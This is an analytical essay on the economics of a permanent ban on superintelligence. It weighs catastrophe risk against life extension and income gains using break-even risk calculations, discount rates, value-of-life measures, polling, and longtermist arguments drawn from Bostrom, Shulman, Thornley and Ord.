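Poor people stand to gain more than rich people, partly because extra income is worth more to them and partly because they tend to have fewer years left to live. Bostrom reports that life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows but does not close the gap in remaining years. All this assumes that poor people would get the new treatments, and they might well have to wait longer for them.

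Some appraisals give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, which philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that prioritarianism favours an earlier launch, because the worse off have less to lose and the old and sick cannot wait for the risk to fall. The effect is moderate. In the simple population, doubling the weight on everyone over 40 raises the break-even risk from 36% to 43%.

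But the old may not be worse off, since they have already had more life. Bostrom rejects this argument with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a genetic condition that will kill them both at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. He thinks it implausible that the child has the stronger claim to the medicine. Anyone who disagrees could instead double the weight on people under 40, which would lower the break-even risk to 29%.

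On a more radical view, about seventy years is a full life, so dying earlier is bad but living much longer adds little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and acknowledges that it would justify waiting significantly longer. Rejuvenation would lose most of its value, and a catastrophe would harm the young far more than the old. In the simple population, where nobody dies before 80, longer life alone would not justify any risk.

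Bostrom replies that extra years seem unattractive because old age now brings illness, loneliness and loss of independence, which rejuvenation would remove or reduce. Many old people value more time highly even now. He cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would trade at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that years after 70 are worth having, though it doesn't show whether a 700th year would be worth as much as a 70th.

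Government analysts would probably use none of these weights. The law professor Cass Sunstein argues that regulators should generally rely on cost-benefit analysis and adjust for distribution only in compelling cases, because welfare and distribution are hard to assess directly. A decision that involves a trade-off between the lives of grandparents and those of their grandchildren may be such a case.

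### What people would pay for humanity to survive

Critics of Bostrom's paper objected that a sum of life-years leaves out much of what living people want, including for humanity to continue. One imagined asking politicians how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. Practically any politician would call it a catastrophe, yet the total life-years of people now alive would not change.

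Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but replied that governments typically decide on a far narrower basis than he does. They place little weight on people who might exist in future millennia, and care relatively little about foreigners living today. They also spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for the current population. His critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Both points seem right. Government budgets show limited concern for later generations, but even limited concern could affect a decision about extinction.

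Cost-benefit analysis has a standard way to include people's concern for others. In *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Posner and Sunstein (2017) point out that people care about animals, foreigners and future generations, and suffer when a policy harms these groups. They argue that agencies should count this loss, and that it is best measured by how much people would pay to prevent it. Shulman and Thornley call this amount altruistic willingness to pay.

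American agencies have occasionally counted what people would pay for things that don't benefit them directly. When the Department of Justice required better building access for wheelchair users, it noted that the rule would pass a cost-benefit test if other people valued that access at pennies each. For a rule against prison rape, it relied on a survey that found Americans would pay over $300,000 to prevent a single case. In 1989, a federal appeals court struck down a method of pricing environmental damage because it left out what people would pay simply for wild places to exist.

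Posner and Sunstein would exclude some preferences, such as those that conflict with the Constitution. They would also ignore the pleasure or distress people feel at the mere fact of regulation. An appraisal of a ban should therefore give no weight to the enjoyment some people get from seeing the government restrain technology companies, or to the resentment others feel at any such restraint.

To add altruistic concern to the formula, let *W* be the value, in life-years, that the average person places on humanity continuing after them. If humanity survives equally well under the ban and after a successful launch, the break-even risk becomes

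*p\** = (*G* − *B*)/(*G* + *W*).

If people cared as much about humanity's survival as about the rest of their own lives, the break-even risk for immediate rejuvenation would fall from 36% to 22%. Each person would then pay about $1,300 to cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000, on top of what they would pay for their own safety. If they would pay only $5 for that reduction, the break-even risk would barely change.

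Nobody knows which figure is closer. Shulman and Thornley suggest, without claiming to have measured it, that Americans might contribute $5 a year each. That would raise $1.65 billion a year, enough for extensive refuges where survivors could rebuild civilization. They also cite a survey in which 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they also asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. If an agency asked people how much they would pay, the answers would probably depend just as much on the wording.

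Shulman and Thornley consider the objection that people care about other people's costs as well as their benefits, and that the two cancel out. They reply that future generations will not have to pay for refuges built today. This reply works less well for a ban, because later generations would go without any cures and income that superintelligence could have provided.

Bostrom points out that grandparents may want a later launch of superintelligence for the sake of their grandchildren, while younger people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents. He thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. An agency that has already counted the grandchildren's own lives would have to avoid counting them again when it considers their grandparents' wishes.

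### Why a poll answer is not a price

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that they want limits on AI. In a September 2023 survey for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, 63% of voters said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*.

The most relevant recent poll is about a bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal regulator sets rules. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill in September 2026. Overall, 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, and 63% of Republicans supported it. Because the question combined a permanent ban with a temporary pause, the result cannot show how many people wanted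 both.

Support for stopping AI looks much weaker when people can choose a milder option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 30% wanted to pause the development of powerful AI until its safety could be assessed, 47% wanted to slow it down, 14% preferred the current pace and 5% preferred a faster one (El Balad, *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*). In the same poll, 73% worried that future AI could threaten human survival, but 69% thought it important to keep competing with China.

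Age differences in these polls partly match the calculation above, in which the young have more to lose from a risky launch. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of adults say AI is developing too fast, and people under 30 are more concerned than those aged 60 or over. But the question was about AI in general, and younger people may be thinking of jobs or personal relationships rather than a risky launch.

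These poll answers don't measure how much people would pay for a ban, because respondents can support one without giving up anything, and a mild preference counts as much as a strong one. The poll questions reported here also don't mention the years of life or income that people might lose under a ban. Each answer reflects both how much the respondent values survival and how dangerous they think AI is, so an agency that took *p* from expert surveys and then added a bonus for public support would count some of the danger twice.

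A better survey would state how far a ban would cut the chance of extinction, describe the treatments and income people would probably forgo, and ask how much they would pay for the ban each year. Even a careful measure of this amount could mislead, because what people will pay for something can differ from how much it improves their lives (Sunstein 2013).

Many respondents might also refuse to name a price. *Rationality or Rationalism?*, a law review article critical of cost-benefit analysis, discusses environmentalists who would accept no sum of money for a dam in the Grand Canyon and who object on moral grounds to being asked what they would pay to stop it. Survey researchers call such answers protest responses. An agency that discarded them from a survey about extinction would exclude some of the people who care most, but if it treated them as infinite prices, a single respondent could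 decide the result of the appraisal.

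## A worked appraisal and how far to trust it

Most agencies exclude altruistic preferences from their totals. An appraisal that does the same has to count only the lives and incomes of the 330 million Americans now alive.

### From inputs to a verdict

In a middle case, every American has exactly 40 years left under the ban. If somebody builds superintelligence and no catastrophe follows, there is an even chance of immediate rejuvenation, which lowers the yearly risk of death to 1 in 1,400. Without rejuvenation, people live as long as they would have under the ban. At a discount rate of 3% on life-years, 40 years count as 23.29 and a rejuvenated life counts as 32.56, so the two outcomes average 27.93. The break-even risk of catastrophe is 1 − 23.29/27.93, or 17%.

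At HHS's value of $611,000 per life-year, Americans' lives are worth about $4,700 trillion under the ban and $5,630 trillion if superintelligence is launched and goes well. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the AI researchers' median estimate, launching it is worth 90% of the second figure, and the ban is worse by about $370 trillion, or 13 years of American GDP. If the risk is about 18%, their mean estimate, the ban is better by roughly $100 trillion.

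The low case below discounts life-years at 7% and assumes the VSL never grows. The high case uses the British discount rate for health effects. It also assumes that rejuvenation is certain and that the death rate stays constant under the ban.

| | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate on life-years | 7% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Life under the ban | exactly 40 years | exactly 40 years | 2.5% risk of death each year |
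| Chance of rejuvenation | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Break-even risk, life-years only | 3% | 17% | 61% |
| With unlimited consumption | 17% | 29% | 66% |
| The same, if incomes grow by 2% a year under the ban | 14% | 25% | 64% |

The income rows use the ceiling from Jones's model with *γ* = 2, where unlimited consumption raises the wellbeing in a year of life from 6 units to 7. The chance of survival needed to make building worthwhile therefore falls by a seventh. In percentage points, the fall is largest when people expect little from the new medicine. In the low case, the required chance based on life-years alone is 97%, so income lowers it by 14 points. In the high case it is 39%, so income lowers it by less than 6 points.

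An agency that needed a single figure could reasonably use the 25% from the last row, since incomes would keep rising under a ban. It would then reject a permanent ban at either the median or the mean risk estimate. In the low case, the ban would fail the cost-benefit test at the median risk once the analyst added income, but pass at the mean. In the high case, it would fail at both.

### The inputs that matter most

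The next table starts from the middle case without income, where the break-even risk is 17%, and varies one input at a time. The inputs that change the result most come first.

| Input | Middle case | Alternative | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate on life-years | 3% | 7% to 0% | 3% to 94% |
| Income gain | none | hundredfold, with *γ* = 1 | 53% |
| Chance of rejuvenation | 50% | 10% to 100% | 4% to 28% |
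| People born later | left out | every citizen-year counts equally | 0% |
| Attitude to gambling with life | neutral | would run at most a 1% risk of death to double 40 years | under 1% |
| Years left under the ban | 40 | 60 to 80 | 8% to 4% |
| Timing of deaths under the ban | everyone in 40 years | same death rate every year | 28% |
| Length of a rejuvenated life | 1,400 years | unlimited | 18% |
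| VSL | $14.1 million | any value | 17% |

The discount rate matters most, even if an agency considers only official rates. The middle case applies 3% directly to life-years. If the VSL grows by 1.1% a year, as HHS assumes, a 3% rate on money gives a break-even risk of 29% and a 7% rate gives 5%. The 3% rate is open to dispute. The 2003 edition of Circular A-4 based it on the real return on long-term government debt, but according to the American Economic Association, one common measure of that return stayed below 3% in every quarter between 2003 and the Circular's revision in 2023. A 2% rate on money, with the same growth in the VSL, would raise the break-even risk to just over 50%.

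At a catastrophe risk of 10%, changing any one of five of these inputs can reverse the middle case's result: the discount rate, the chance of rejuvenation, later births, the attitude to risk, and medical progress under the ban. Economists have good evidence on at most one of them, the discount rate. They have spent decades measuring the VSL, but it makes no difference to the result here and has only a small effect once the appraisal includes income.

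The table leaves out any delay before the cure arrives because the middle case assumes everyone has exactly 40 years left. Nobody would then die during a 20-year delay, so the delay wouldn't reduce the cure's benefit. If ages are instead spread evenly from 0 to 80, the same delay lowers the break-even risk from 22% to 13%.

Expert estimates of *p* span a wider range than any of these. For someone whose estimate is at either extreme, the other inputs would not change the result of the appraisal.

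### The cost of enforcement

There seems to be no published estimate of what enforcing a permanent ban would cost, but the cost would have to be very large to change the appraisal much. In the middle case, enforcement would have to cost $56 trillion in present value, or about $1.7 trillion a year for ever, to raise the break-even risk by one percentage point. That annual cost is 6% of American GDP. Inspectors, chip registries and satellite monitoring would surely cost far less.

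The harms outside the budget could be larger. Bostrom warns that a pause might require a strong control apparatus and make the world more totalitarian. A pause might also cause a recession, and people who expect less from the future might fight harder over what there is. If constant surveillance and economic gloom made life under the ban 5% worse, the break-even risk in the middle case would rise from 17% to 21%. Nobody knows whether 5% is right, but an appraisal that included only the inspectors' salaries would leave out most of what critics of a ban fear.

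### The chance that the ban fails

A ban can also fail, for example if a government runs a secret programme or a country refuses to sign. If superintelligence built illegally were no more dangerous than superintelligence built legally, the chance of failure would not change the break-even risk, because it would reduce the benefits given up and the danger removed in the same proportion.

But Bostrom gives several reasons why AI built after a failed pause might be more dangerous. Work could move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states. A national security exemption could shift work from civilian to military laboratories, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety work. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the ban, making progress explosive once the ban broke down. In the extreme case, superintelligence would eventually run on consumer hardware that no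 government could control.

If a failed ban would double the catastrophe risk, a one-in-four chance of failure would raise the break-even risk in the middle case from 17% to 25%. With a one-in-two chance of failure, the ban could never break even, because it would leave the overall risk of catastrophe unchanged and still lose half the benefits.

Governments cannot easily reduce the chance of failure without raising the other costs. Bostrom argues that a loosely enforced agreement would leave development to the states least willing to cooperate, while a tightly enforced one would increase the risk of global tyranny. He also counts a pause that becomes a permanent ban as a failure. Supporters of a permanent ban would call that a success, but his argument about enforcement applies either way.

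### Other catastrophes

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) points out that delaying superintelligence could increase other existential risks, because superintelligence could reduce most of them. He is most concerned about synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical construction of machines atom by atom. He concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the sum of the others, and to increase it if the risk from AI is low.

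Under a permanent ban, those other risks would continue indefinitely. Suppose they had a 0.5% chance of killing everyone each year, which adds up to 18% over 40 years. If a successful launch of superintelligence would remove them, the break-even risk in the middle case would rise from 17% to 23%.

Superintelligence could also make the world more dangerous without attacking anyone, for example by helping many groups design weapons. If a launch that went well still added a 0.5% yearly risk of everyone's death, the break-even risk would fall to 6%. Bostrom raises the possibility that slightly weaker AI systems could spread the ability to make bioweapons, and a ban on superintelligence alone would leave those systems in place. An analyst therefore has to estimate these risks both with and without a ban, and it is unclear whether the correction would raise or lower the break-even risk.

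### Using the VSL for a 10% risk

Economists derive the value of a statistical life (VSL) from risks of death near 1 in 10,000. Removing a 10% risk of death is worth $1.18 million to each person at the US Department of Transportation's 2021 VSL of $11.8 million, and $1.42 million at its current VSL of $14.2 million. Most people do not have that much to pay.

The sum is too high because each dollar that people pay makes the next one harder to give up. Jones's wellbeing function can show how much this matters. With *γ* = 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/*c*, or 6 at today's consumption of 1. Someone who faces a risk *p* of immediate death would pay to remove it until

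7 − 1/*c* = (1 − *p*) × 6.

At a risk of 10%, *c* is 0.625, so this person would give up at most 37.5% of their consumption for the rest of their life. Multiplying the risk by the value of a life-year instead gives 60%.

This maximum is called willingness to pay. Willingness to accept is the smallest compensation for which someone would agree to run the risk. For that, the wellbeing of a richer life times the chance of surviving has to equal 6:

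(1 − *p*) × (7 − 1/*c*) = 6.

| Risk of death | VSL method | Most people would pay to remove it | Least people would accept to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 38% | 200% |
| 20% | 120% | 55% | no sum is enough |

All the entries are percentages of consumption in every remaining year. At the risks economists study, the three methods agree, so officials have never needed to choose between them. At a 10% risk, people would accept it only if their consumption tripled. Above a risk of about 14%, again the income ceiling, no amount of money would persuade them to accept it.

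### Who would have to pay whom

The measure an agency should use depends on who has the right to decide. Willingness to pay is the natural measure of the danger if companies have a right to build superintelligence, because people who object would have to pay them to stop. If the public has a right not to face the danger, the companies would have to buy its consent, so the agency should use willingness to accept.

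This choice can reverse the result. Suppose superintelligence carries a 20% risk of killing everyone. A woman has 40 years left and expects no benefit from the new medicine. A man has five years left, and a cure would give him 40. If building is legal, she would pay up to 55% of her consumption to stop it, but no sum could compensate him for losing the cure, so a ban fails the test. If building is illegal, he would pay up to 84% of his consumption to allow it, but no sum could compensate her for the risk, so the ban stays.

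In this example the winners could never compensate the losers, so under EPA's version of the test the existing law would stand, whatever it is. Counting years of life favours building under either law, because he gains 27 expected years and she loses 8. But this method assumes that a year is worth the same to both of them, and it ignores consent.

The break-even risks in life-years don't use the VSL, so its failure at large risks doesn't affect them. But they have a similar weakness, because they rest on the assumption that people accept a large gamble with their lives whenever it raises their life expectancy. The table of inputs shows that a more cautious attitude can lower the middle case's break-even risk from 17% to below 1%.

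### Evidence from Covid-19

Covid-19 is the nearest thing to a test of these methods at a larger risk. In his paper on reducing A.I.'s existential risk, Jones cites a model he built with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow in 2020. Using an early estimate of the death rate, 0.44%, they found that society would be willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic. Americans gave up about 4%, though Jones does not regard that as the right amount. The model and observed behaviour therefore differed by a factor of seven at a risk of less than half a per cent, and the size of the gap at a 10% risk is unknown.

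The economist Jonathan Colmer suspects that official methods err in the other direction. He argues that estimates of the benefits of Covid-19 measures were probably too low, though by how much is very uncertain, and he doubts that conventional ways of valuing mortality help much in such a crisis. Both kinds of error appear in the table, where the VSL overstates what people could pay to remove a 10% risk and understates what they would demand to accept it.

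### Several catastrophes at once

Standard appraisals consider one policy at a time. In *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, Martin and Pindyck (2017) study a society that faces several possible catastrophes, such as a climate disaster, nuclear terrorism and a "mega-virus". In an earlier paper, they showed that decisions to avert such events depend on one another, so simple cost-benefit analysis fails. That paper covered only catastrophes that destroy wealth, and the 2017 paper adds catastrophes that kill.

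For example, suppose people face two independent 10% risks of death, and removing either would cost 30% of their consumption. Under Jones's function, they would pay up to 38% to remove one, so each measure passes on its own. Removing both would cost 60%, but they would pay at most 53% for that, so two appraisals that are each correct by themselves would together lead to too much spending.

The problem is negligible for cheap measures. Shulman and Thornley's whole package would cost about 1.4% of one year's GDP, so paying for it would hardly affect what Americans could spend on anything else. The problem would be serious for a ban that cost people a large share of their future income, if governments were also making large sacrifices to prevent pandemics or climate change.

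### Weitzman's argument about extreme losses

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change, argued that a small chance of an extreme loss can outweigh everything else in an appraisal. He called this result the Dismal Theorem. Bailey's *How Much Should We Pay to Avoid the Tiny Risk* summarises Weitzman as concluding that some consequences are so disastrous, however unlikely, that cost-benefit analysis should not apply to them.

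The argument depends on whether losses grow faster than their probabilities shrink. In Jones's function with *γ* = 2, falls in consumption to a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of today's level reduce wellbeing by 9, 99 and 999 units. If the probabilities of these falls are 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, each adds about 0.1 units to the expected loss. If the pattern continues, the total grows without limit as the analyst includes ever less likely disasters. If each step were instead 100 times less likely than the one before, the total would quickly approach a finite limit.

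William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, replied that Weitzman assumes societies are so averse to risk that they would spend unlimited amounts to avoid a tiny chance of ruin. People don't behave like that. They drive to work and fly on holiday, and governments spend little on watching for asteroids.

Weitzman's problem has a further answer when the catastrophe is death. In Jones's function, wellbeing falls to zero, the value assigned to death, once consumption drops to a seventh of today's. The unlimited losses all come from consumption below that level, where people would be worse off than dead. Extinction itself has a finite cost, at most $4,700 trillion for Americans in the middle case, so a very small chance of it has a small expected cost. The problem would return only if superintelligence might keep people alive in conditions much worse than death.

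A very unlikely benefit can also dominate a superintelligence appraisal, so an official who dismisses remote catastrophes as speculation should be equally wary of remote cures. Without discounting, even a 1% chance of rejuvenation raises expected life after a launch from 40 years to 53.6, which would justify a 25% risk of killing everyone. At a 3% discount rate, the same chance would justify a risk of only about 0.4%.

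### Preparing for the worst case

If nobody can estimate the probabilities, officials might follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule usually leads to bad decisions, since anyone who always followed it would never cross a road. But Sunstein defends it for some decisions in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021). The case for it is strongest when officials cannot assign probabilities, when one option's worst outcome is far worse than the others', and when avoiding that outcome does not require giving up too much.

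Superintelligence plausibly meets the condition about probabilities, because survey estimates of the risk change with the wording of the question.

The comparison of worst outcomes is less clear. If superintelligence kills everyone at once, Americans lose an average of 40 years of life each. Under a ban, they keep most or all of those years unless something else goes badly wrong, such as an engineered pandemic that superintelligence would have stopped or a nuclear war over an alleged secret AI programme. Those outcomes might be almost as bad for people now alive.

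The condition about cost is the most problematic. If superintelligence would probably have cured ageing, a ban is one of the most expensive policies ever proposed, and maximin is hard to defend. If the cure is unlikely or would come too late for most people, the cost is much lower and maximin looks more reasonable. Applying Sunstein's conditions therefore removes the need for *p*, but it still requires *G* and so the same medical forecast as the ordinary appraisal.

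### What official guidance prescribes

Under the 2003 edition of Circular A-4, agencies should formally analyze uncertainty, with probability distributions for the important inputs, when a rule would have economic effects of more than $1 billion a year. When the science is too weak for that, they may present several plausible scenarios without assigning them probabilities. When they cannot quantify an important effect, the Circular recommends finding how large it would have to be to change the result. The Green Book calls this threshold a switching value. The break-even risk is a threshold of the same kind, so an appraisal of a ban can follow official guidance without an agreed estimate of *p*.

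The guidance gives much less direction on what to decide when the threshold falls inside the range of plausible estimates, as it does here. *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, describes such cases as a major blind spot of cost-benefit analysis. It criticizes OMB's advice as vague and possibly behind the state of the art even in 2003. It adds that decision science has advanced since then but still has no agreed method for uncertain catastrophes. The post looks for a model in the regulation on environmental impact statements in force when it was published, which had its own provisions for uncertainty.

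The Circular tells agencies to consider whether further research would justify delaying the decision. This advice counts against a strictly permanent ban, because better evidence on the catastrophe risk or on ageing could easily reverse the appraisal's result. An indefinite ban would let a government act on that evidence.

### A checklist for appraisals of a ban

- Check that the analyst counted both the deaths a catastrophe would cause and the years of life that superintelligence might add.
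- Find out what *p* measures. It should be the risk if somebody builds superintelligence, at the best available time, and the analyst should value outcomes that people survive separately.
- See whether the discount rate applies to money or to life-years, and whether the VSL grows.
- Look for explicit forecasts of medicine with and without the ban, including when a cure would arrive and who would get it.
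- Ask whose lives the analyst counted, and what happens to the result if people born later count too.
- Make sure that extra income counts for less as people get richer, and that incomes also grow under the ban.
- Check for an allowance for a failed ban, for the loss of freedom that enforcement might bring, and for other catastrophes in both worlds.
- If the analyst put a price on large risks, find out whether it measures what people would pay or what they would accept.
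- Distrust a single total. A useful appraisal gives the break-even risk for several sets of inputs and names the inputs that would reverse the verdict.

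## How the longtermist verdict differs

Government discounting gives little weight to the far future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, everything after the first hundred years makes up about 5% of the value of a future that stays the same for ever. Longtermists usually refuse to discount future lives this way. If the future lasts a billion years and every year counts equally, the first hundred years make up a ten-millionth of its value.

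### The cost of delay and the cost of extinction

The best-known version of the argument begins with what humanity loses by waiting. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, counts about 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He estimates that an advanced civilisation might get 10⁴² computer operations a second from each star, and that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ or fewer. The supercluster could then run about 10³⁸ simulated human minds at a time, so each century of delay in settling it loses roughly 10³⁸ possible lives, or 10²⁹ a second. Counting only biological humans, and assuming 10 billion could live around an average star, he still puts the loss at more than 10 trillion lives a second.

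Bostrom argues that for a utilitarian, who judges choices by the total wellbeing they produce, these numbers favour safety over developing technology as fast as possible. A delay loses only the lives from a few years or decades, whereas extinction loses all future lives. He concludes that cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, since each amounts to 1% of a billion-year future. By the same reasoning, a hundred-year ban on superintelligence would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than 1 in 10 million.

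This comparison depends only on how long the future lasts, because the size of the future population cancels out. Population size matters when longtermists weigh future people against present ones. Many longtermists now use Bostrom's phrase "astronomical waste". According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, writers usually use it for the larger loss from humanity never expanding, rather than the loss from expanding late.

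### If only existing people count

The conclusion changes on a person-affecting view. If nobody now alive will survive long enough to benefit from settling other stars, extinction would take an average of 40 years of life from each of about six billion people, the population when Bostrom wrote. He considered that a disaster similar in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not automatically come before everything else.

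But he also thought it overconfident to put the chance of radical life extension in our lifetimes below 1%, and even a 1% chance of living for billions of years could be worth an enormous amount. More wealth alone might not be worth as much, since Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means, but longer life and greater mental powers might keep their value better. Someone who cares about existing people would then have to weigh their risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a catastrophe, and would want speed as well as safety.

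Bostrom's 2026 paper quantifies that balance from a person-affecting view, which he has since said he doesn't endorse all things considered. He had planned to analyse timing from the standpoint of future generations too, but left that for later work that "might never get done". The two papers therefore answer different questions. A government's discount rate would also remove nearly all the value of those billions of years.

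### When permanence is the catastrophe

Longtermism does not necessarily support a permanent ban. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes anything that could permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. If humanity can reach most of its potential only with superintelligence, giving it up permanently would be an existential catastrophe, even though it would kill nobody.

Few people outside longtermism would see it that way. *Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes discussing extinction and stagnation separately, because many more moral theories give reasons to fear extinction than to fear stagnation. Someone who wants her grandchildren to live good lives has a strong reason to prevent extinction, but she may not mind if humanity never leaves the solar system.

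The break-even formula still applies to the longtermist's choice, although *p* has to include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. Let *F* be the expected value of humanity's long-run future under a permanent ban, as a share of its value if superintelligence turns out well. Building is worth 1 − *p* and the ban is worth *F*, so the ban is better if *p* is above 1 − *F*. If *p* is 10%, the ban is better only if *F* is above 90%. Someone who thinks superintelligence is indispensable would put *F* near zero and prefer to build even at a risk of 95%, if those were the only two options.

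Nobody knows *F*. One reason to think it is high is that ordinary science might achieve in 10,000 years what superintelligence would achieve in ten, and longtermists can accept that delay. But humanity would have to survive that long. Shulman and Thornley cite Ord's estimates that the existential risk over the next century is 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war. If those risks stayed the same in every later century, humanity would have only a 4% chance of lasting 10,000 years. So *F* can be high only if people bring such risks close to zero without superintelligence.

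Later governments could repeal a permanent ban. Suppose the ban has a 1-in-10 chance of lasting forever, which would cost humanity everything of long-run value. Otherwise, somebody eventually builds superintelligence, with a 5% risk of the same loss. The ban then preserves 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, of the future's value on average, so it is better than building superintelligence today if building today carries a risk above 14.5%. A longtermist who thinks superintelligence is essential could therefore support a legally permanent ban in the hope that it will be repealed.

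That hope could be misplaced, because postponement can become a habit. Officials might put off the launch when the date arrived, and again on each new date. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. It could happen even if everyone involved were consistent, because if the people in charge always came from groups with decades of healthy life ahead of them, each generation of leaders would have its own reasons to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but worries more about delay under a single dominant actor or an international body with wide discretion.

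### Other dangers during a delay

Even for a longtermist, delay is much worse than Bostrom's figure of ten million years per percentage point of existential risk suggests, because other catastrophes could happen in the meantime. On Ord's figures, pandemics and nuclear war together carry an existential risk of about 3% over a century. If superintelligence would have removed those dangers at once, a hundred-year delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI from, say, 20% to about 17%. A century of research might well achieve that, but it is a far larger reduction than the 1 in 10 million that Bostrom's figure implies.

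Binder (2021) studies this trade-off in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*. In that model, as Bostrom summarises it, it is best to launch once the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the yearly risk from everything else. By Ord's figures, that risk is about 0.03% a year, so longtermists should wait as long as each year of research adds more than about 0.03 percentage points to the chance of a safe launch. Binder was nonetheless surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few per cent, and found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

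Slower progress may not be safer in general either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) gives two reasons why speeding up all technology equally could lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. Society would spend less time at each dangerous stage, and it would sooner become rich enough to make bigger sacrifices for safety. A ban on superintelligence, however, would stop only one technology. It could lengthen the period in which engineered pathogens threaten humanity while removing a larger threat, and the paper's result does not show which effect is bigger.

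### Long delays for people now alive

For present people, the first 50 years of a ban cause nearly all the loss. With a constant death rate of 2.5% a year and a 3% discount rate on life-years, a delay of *T* years multiplies the expected gain from superintelligence by *e*^(−0.055*T*). A 50-year delay leaves 6% of the gain, and a 100-year delay leaves 0.4%.

| How long the ban lasts | Share of the gain that people now alive lose | Share of the future that a longtermist loses |
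|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 42% | 0.000001% |
| 50 years | 94% | 0.000005% |
| 100 years | 99.6% | 0.00001% |
| For ever | 100% | 1 − *F*, from almost nothing to almost everything |

The last column assumes a billion-year future and leaves out other catastrophes and any change in the risk from AI. The pattern for present people does not depend much on the assumption of a constant death rate. If everyone instead dies at 80 and ages are spread evenly, a 50-year delay leaves 15% of the gain from a safe launch, and a 100-year delay leaves none because everyone now alive will have died.

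Safety research during the delay hardly helps present people if the delay is long. With immediate rejuvenation and a constant death rate, launching today is better for them than a permanent ban if the risk is below 44%. If the ban instead ends after 50 years and superintelligence is by then completely safe, the threshold falls only to 41%. For a 100-year ban, it is again 44%, to the nearest percentage point. If that 100-year ban were made permanent, the average person now alive would lose about three weeks of discounted life.

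An appraisal that counts only present people therefore gives a government almost no guidance on whether a very long ban should ever end. For a longtermist who thinks *F* is low, that is the most important question about the ban.

### The case for keeping longtermism out of policy

Shulman and Thornley think governments should not base catastrophe policy on longtermist reasoning, because it goes further than voters will accept. Even on Bostrom's cautious assumption of 10²³ people alive at a time for a billion years, the future contains 10³² years of life, while everyone now alive has about 3 × 10¹¹ years left in total. Cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 10²⁰ would then be worth more than all those remaining years.

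A government that took longtermism seriously might pay researchers in dangerous fields large salaries to do something else. It might build underground colonies whose residents never leave, so that they could restart civilisation after a disaster. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut spending on pensions, medical care, parks and the arts.

Shulman and Thornley argue that avoiding such extremes would sacrifice little, because governments that funded every measure against catastrophe that passes a cost-benefit test would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist government would. The world spends so little now that both approaches recommend many of the same first steps. Further spending achieves less, partly because measures overlap. In one of their examples, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance of causing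 an existential catastrophe if it does, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and an early-warning network would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other would remove only another quarter of a point.

They therefore want longtermists to commit to a political compromise. Longtermists could still try to raise people's altruistic willingness to pay, but they should not push governments to go beyond it. Otherwise, voters might fear that longtermists would use the state to burden them, and might refuse to cooperate at all.

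### Ord's objections

Ord, a leading longtermist, disputed much of this in comments on a draft. He argued that longtermism doesn't have to demand extreme sacrifices, because someone can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still think there are limits on what a government may force some to endure for the benefit of others. He also said that concern about extinction doesn't have to depend on how many people might live in the future, since some people feel a duty not to break a chain of 10,000 generations. He suggested a long-term budget of 1% of world output.

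Thornley replied that he and Shulman meant the argument from the enormous future population. Other arguments might avoid overshooting, he said, but a government can't use them to work out how much risk a billion dollars must remove to be worth spending. That is a fair answer about budgets, where officials need a cut-off. Ord's limits on sacrifice seem more important for a ban, because dying people cannot opt out of it.

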